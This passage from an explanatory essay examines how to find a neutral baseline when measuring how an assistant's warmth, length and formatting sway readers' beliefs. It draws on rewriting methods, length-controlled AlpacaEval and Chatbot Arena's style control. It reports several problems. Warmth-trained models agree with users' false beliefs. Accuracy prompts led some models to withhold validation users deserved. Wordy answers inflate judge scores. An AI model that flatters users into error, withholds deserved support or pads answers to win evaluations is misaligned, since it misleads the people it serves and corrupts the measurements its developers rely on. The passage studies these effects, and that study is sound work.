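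Older text is less likely to have this problem. *ELEPHANT* takes most of its personal conflicts from a collection published in 2020. Shu and colleagues used the spring 2024 versions of Wikipedia articles because the latest versions had been revised the most, but those versions could include sentences that editors had written with an assistant. For some questions, older text can't be used. The four-week magnesium trial appeared in 2025, so no human answer from before ChatGPT could have the same content as the assistant's reply.

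## Can a neutral version of a message be constructed?

A researcher who can't find a neutral text could try to make one. The easiest way is to give the assistant's reply to a language model and ask for the same information in neutral wording. This works for any question, including one about a trial too recent to be covered in older human writing, and it keeps most of the content. But the rewriting model has a default style too. A model asked to remove the compliment from the magnesium reply may also shorten the sentences, drop a caveat or change "may help a little" to "offers modest benefits".

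A model rewriting a message can make extra changes even when the instructions forbid them. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, told GPT-4o to change one feature of some film reviews and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected the typos too.

An instruction meant to remove bias can also overcorrect. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 500 conversations. A system prompt that told them to prioritise accuracy made all eight less sycophantic, but seven more often withheld validation the user deserved. About half of these new failures were severe. In a smaller test with four models, a version of the prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two. A reply that withholds deserved validation is no more neutral than one that praises a bad decision.

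### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues found a way to make the rewriter's habits largely cancel. They designed it to test reward models, but it would work with any measured outcome, including readers' beliefs. To find the effect of warmth, a researcher would do the following:

1. Ask a model to remove the warmth from a warm reply and change nothing else.
2. Give the result to the same model and ask it to put the warmth back, again changing nothing else.
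3. Measure the outcome for both rewrites and subtract the cool one's result from the warm one's.

If a reply is cool, the model first rewrites it to add warmth, then rewrites that version to remove the warmth. The researcher averages the difference in score between the two rewrites over many replies and never uses the original's score.

Suppose, for example, that warmth in the magnesium reply raises belief by 0.03, and that the rewriter also tidies the text, which raises belief by 0.04.

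| Version | Warm? | Tidied? | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reply | Yes | No | 0.68 |
| First rewrite | No | Yes | 0.69 |
| Second rewrite | Yes | Yes | 0.72 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0.68 − 0.69 = −0.01, as if warmth made readers slightly more sceptical. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer, 0.72 − 0.69 = 0.03, because both were tidied.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should have no effect, whether a film review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did, then estimated how much the vowel changed a reward model's score. One of these reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite (the single-rewrite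 estimate) would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by two points, but comparing the two rewrites (the double-rewrite estimate) gives an effect of zero. As the researchers added more typos, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The researchers also applied the method to real reward models. Length seemed to matter a great deal when they simply compared the scores of long and short replies, but its estimated effect was much smaller when they rewrote the replies twice. Part of the reputed bias towards length may come from other differences between long and short replies. This result fits the modest preference for padding that Bharadwaj and colleagues found with the same method.

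The proof that the method works assumes that the rewriter's accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. It also assumes that those changes and the feature of interest add separately to the outcome, so that tidying, for example, helps a warm message exactly as much as a cool one.

The first assumption is doubtful for tone. A model making a reply warmer may add "you could notice a real difference", which it is less likely to add when making one cooler. If that line raises belief by 0.02, the estimated effect of warmth will be 0.05 instead of 0.03. Something like this happened in the exercise example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, where the padded reply was also more hedged. Reading a sample of the rewrites would reveal obvious cases, but Reber and colleagues acknowledge that judging the quality of a rewrite remains subjective.

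Even a perfect double rewrite would not identify the neutral level of warmth. Belief is 0.03 higher after the warm version than after the cool one, but this could be because warmth inflates belief by 0.03, because coolness depresses it by 0.03, or because the neutral level lies somewhere in between. The cool rewrite also still has the bullet points and bold type, plus whatever the rewriter added, so it isn't a plain note.

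The measured effect of warmth can also depend on the starting text. Removing warmth from replies that have it may change readers' beliefs by a different amount than adding warmth to replies that lack it. A study of a warm default needs to measure the effect of removing warmth, because the assistant doesn't normally write replies that lack it.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

A researcher can remove the effect of style by calculation instead of rewriting the messages. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a model answers 805 instructions and GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The judgements favoured long answers, so developers could raise a model's score by making it wordier.

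The researchers fitted a formula to the judgements:

> log-odds of preferring the model's answer = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term covers the general difference in quality between the two models, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term is

> φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of the differences)

where φ measures how much length matters for that pair of models. The tanh function levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. After fitting the formula, the researchers set the length term to zero and calculated how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long.

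For example, a model might have a 60% chance of winning on one instruction, a log-odds of 0.41. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and φ is 0.5, length contributes 0.5 × tanh(1), or 0.38. Without that contribution, the log-odds are about 0.02 and the chance of winning falls to 51%.

The adjustment removed much of the advantage of wordiness. When GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous replies, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

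But the adjustment doesn't establish a neutral length, because "equally long" here means as long as GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers, which averaged 2,049 characters. GPT-4 Turbo's own score is 50% with or without the adjustment, just as a default reply measured against itself always scores zero.

Statistical adjustment also needs the texts to overlap in the feature being adjusted for. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating how length affects a model's win rate requires both long and short answers from that model. AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Dubois and colleagues show how badly the calculation can go wrong. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for good answers about as long as the baseline's. The formula then attributed the many losses to shortness and raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A safeguard in the final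 version reduced this to 12.2%. A study of influence would have the same problem if every default reply had bullet points and no human text did, because the formula could not separate the effect of bullet points from that of the source.

Chatbot Arena uses a similar adjustment. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, announced it in August 2024. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain, the site already fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to people's votes, and they added a term for each style feature:

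> log-odds that the left reply wins = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

Each β is a model's strength, and each z is the difference between the two replies in length, headings, bold text or lists. The difference in length is divided by the replies' combined length, so 520 tokens (words or parts of words) against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. Each γ is the weight that voters gave to a feature, and length had by far the largest weight. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

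In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the formula. Replies with a neutral tone won 41% of their contests against positive ones and 36% against very positive ones. Once the formula also accounted for length and formatting, tone mattered much less, with weights of about 0.03 for very positive and −0.03 for neutral, compared with 0.24 for length.

A Gemini model assigned the tone labels, which seem to reflect content as well as tone. One published example of a "very negative" reply answers a question about when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply explains that this never happened and calls the question nonsense, so much of its negativity comes from correcting the user.

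Style control is still in use. Arena's *FAQ*, written after the site changed its name again, describes it as an extension of the current ranking model. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into contests. The site found two new biases in those votes and added a term for each. One favoured the model on the left, and the other favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

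A researcher could fit the same kind of formula to readers' beliefs. The main danger is that the length term would include the effect of any content that tends to come with length. If longer replies about magnesium also describe more trials, the adjustment would count part of the evidence's effect as style and remove it. Li and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results, since length may correlate with quality, and they hoped to run randomised trials.

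### Can style change without content?

Rewriting and statistical adjustment both treat a style feature as separable from the rest of the message. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, tested whether prompts can change one feature alone. They surveyed 127 papers on conversational agents, picked 12 common style words and put each into an instruction of the form "Please be concise in your response". Three models answered everyday and task-related messages with and without each instruction. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then judged whether the styled or the default reply showed more of each of the 12 features. If it picked the styled reply 50% of the time for a feature, that would mean the instruction had no effect on that feature.

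Telling a model to be concise made its replies seem less expert and less helpful. Those replies beat the default on expertise in only 25.6% of comparisons and on helpfulness in 23.2%. Telling it to be impartial, an obvious choice for a researcher who wants a neutral baseline, also tended to make its replies seem colder. They beat the default on empathy in 40.1% of comparisons.

Attempts to restore lost expertise were only partly successful. Llama 3 beat its default on concision 81% of the time when told to be concise, but only 48% when told to be concise and expert. Adjusting the model's internal activity to restore the expertise lowered the concision figure to 37%. Some pairs of instructions worked well together, though. Qwen3 seemed more polite when told to be polite and efficient than when told only to be polite.

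A small model rated the replies, which came from short, artificial exchanges, and no people rated them. LLM evaluators' ratings often differ from people's in how they treat length, so "less expert" may partly mean "shorter". The study also used the default as its baseline. Its title could equally have described the default as sounding more expert than a concise reply, and the data can't show which of the two gives the right impression of expertise.

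Changing the style can also change whether the answer is right. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o write warmer versions of the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations. They told it to preserve the exact meaning, content and factual accuracy, and checked a random 50 of the rewrites. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the warm replies and asked the original and warm versions of each model the same questions.

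| Test | Increase in wrong answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories and other disinformation | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, controlling for the task and model. The increase was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

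The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were significantly lower than the warm models' in 79% of the conditions tested. This comparison resembles rewriting twice, because both versions went through similar training and any effect of the training should largely cancel out. It shows that the warm and cold models differ, but not which of them is neutral.

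In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) objected that fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the tone of the training examples. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained some models on the original replies and others on warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the tests that both studies used.

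| Test | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| Trivia | Qwen3 8B | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| Trivia | DeepSeek-R1 | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| Common falsehoods | Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| Common falsehoods | Qwen3 8B | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| Common falsehoods | DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 |

Accuracy fell in all six rows, but training on the warm replies lowered it more than training on the original ones in only two. In this experiment, most of the harm came from the training itself rather than the warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the long, casual training conversations and the short factual tests. The cold models in the earlier study are evidence that training alone did little harm there, perhaps because it used about a tenth as many conversations. Shi and colleagues label the condition with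 the original replies "no-tone", but ChatGPT wrote those replies, so the control group learned the tone of an older default style.

The two studies differ on how much warmth itself worsens a model's answers, but neither supports the idea that a developer can change a model's tone without changing its answers. A baseline made by telling or training a model to answer neutrally is therefore likely to differ from the default in content. Rewriting a finished message is safer, because a researcher can list its claims and reject any version that adds, drops or alters one.

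### Several baselines at once

If no single version is clearly neutral, a researcher can measure the effect against several and report the range. The table shows this for the magnesium example, using the invented beliefs from earlier sections. Two of the baselines were written by a base model, one in the style of an abstract and the other in the style of a forum post.

| Baseline | Belief | Effect of sales pitch | Effect of default reply |
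|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 0.57 | +0.17 | +0.11 |
| Plain note | 0.60 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Default reply | 0.68 | +0.06 | 0 |
| Forum post | 0.70 | +0.04 | −0.02 |

The pitch makes readers keener on magnesium under all four baselines, raising belief by 0.04 to 0.17, but the default's effect changes direction depending on the baseline. A reader who sees only one row would not know that the conclusion about the pitch is more robust than the one about the default.

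Each new baseline requires only one more group of readers, and the comparisons are then done by subtraction. Changing the baseline in AlpacaEval requires no new data. Dubois and colleagues show that their fitted formula can predict what the whole leaderboard would look like if any other model on it were the baseline.

A range of this kind shows how much the answer depends on the choice of baseline, but it is easily mistaken for a margin of error. Each figure in it also has its own sampling error. Adding a baseline can widen the range but never narrow it, so someone could make an effect look very uncertain by including a bizarre baseline, or make it look precise by using three companies' defaults, which may be similar in style. Choosing the baselines before collecting the data, and giving a reason for each, would limit both kinds of manipulation. The range also doesn't help a regulator with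 a threshold of 0.07 decide whether the pitch passes, because it exceeds the threshold on two baselines and passes on the other two.

### The belief that the evidence warrants

Another approach turns the third sense of "neutral" from the first section into a measurement, by asking whether a presentation leaves readers as confident as the evidence warrants. If w(c) is the belief that content c warrants, the distortion caused by presentation p is

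> b(c, p) − w(c)

Comparing the belief a message produces with the belief the evidence warrants requires no baseline text, and a plain message can fail this test. If the magnesium evidence warrants a belief of 0.64, the plain note (0.60) leaves readers 0.04 too low and the default reply (0.68) leaves them 0.04 too high. Steyvers and colleagues were working towards this standard when they matched an explanation's wording to the model's confidence.

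w(c) is hard to find. Questions with known answers help, but a single one can mislead. For example, a claim may be true even though the available evidence warrants only 60% confidence. A presentation that pushes readers to 90% would then look better than one that leaves them at 60%, because it brings them closer to the truth. The overconfidence shows up only across many claims. If 60 of 100 such claims are true, readers who are 60% sure of each have an average squared error of 0.24, while readers who are 90% sure have an average squared error of 0.33. The standard therefore works best for large sets of checkable questions, like those that Ibrahim and colleagues used. They scored the models' answers and did not measure what readers came to believe, so they could not apply the standard.

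Many questions that people ask assistants have no established answer to check against. A bigger trial could settle how much magnesium helps on average, but not whether it would help a particular reader. A panel of experts could estimate the warranted belief, though they might disagree about how much weight to give an observational study relative to a trial. If they do, w(c) is a range, and a presentation clearly distorts only if it moves readers' beliefs outside that range.

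Readers also start with different beliefs. Suppose the evidence should double a reader's odds that magnesium works. A sceptic who began at 30% should end at 46%, and an optimist who began at 70% should end at 82%. A message that left both at 64% would produce the right average but leave each of them with the wrong belief. Measuring each reader's change in odds would solve this problem, but the correct change also varies between readers. Someone who had already read about the trial shouldn't move at all, because the message tells them nothing new. And the version that leaves regular ChatGPT users with the right belief may mislead newcomers, who haven't learned to discount its enthusiasm.

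For questions of value, there may be no warranted belief to find. The participants who split a possible lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity could be wrong about what a donation achieves, but evidence can't establish how much they ought to give. Researchers could check whether a message left participants with accurate beliefs about the charity, but that would miss any change in how much they cared about strangers compared with themselves, which a flattering or guilt-inducing tone might well affect. The magnesium case has a smaller version of the same problem, because the value of slightly better sleep depends on the buyer.

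The standard also doesn't take method into account. If a smoker underestimates the risk of cancer, a message that terrifies them into the correct estimate counts as neutral, and so does one that calmly explains the figures. People who object to manipulation often object to the means as well as the result, so they would want to tell these two messages apart, which requires looking at the wording again.
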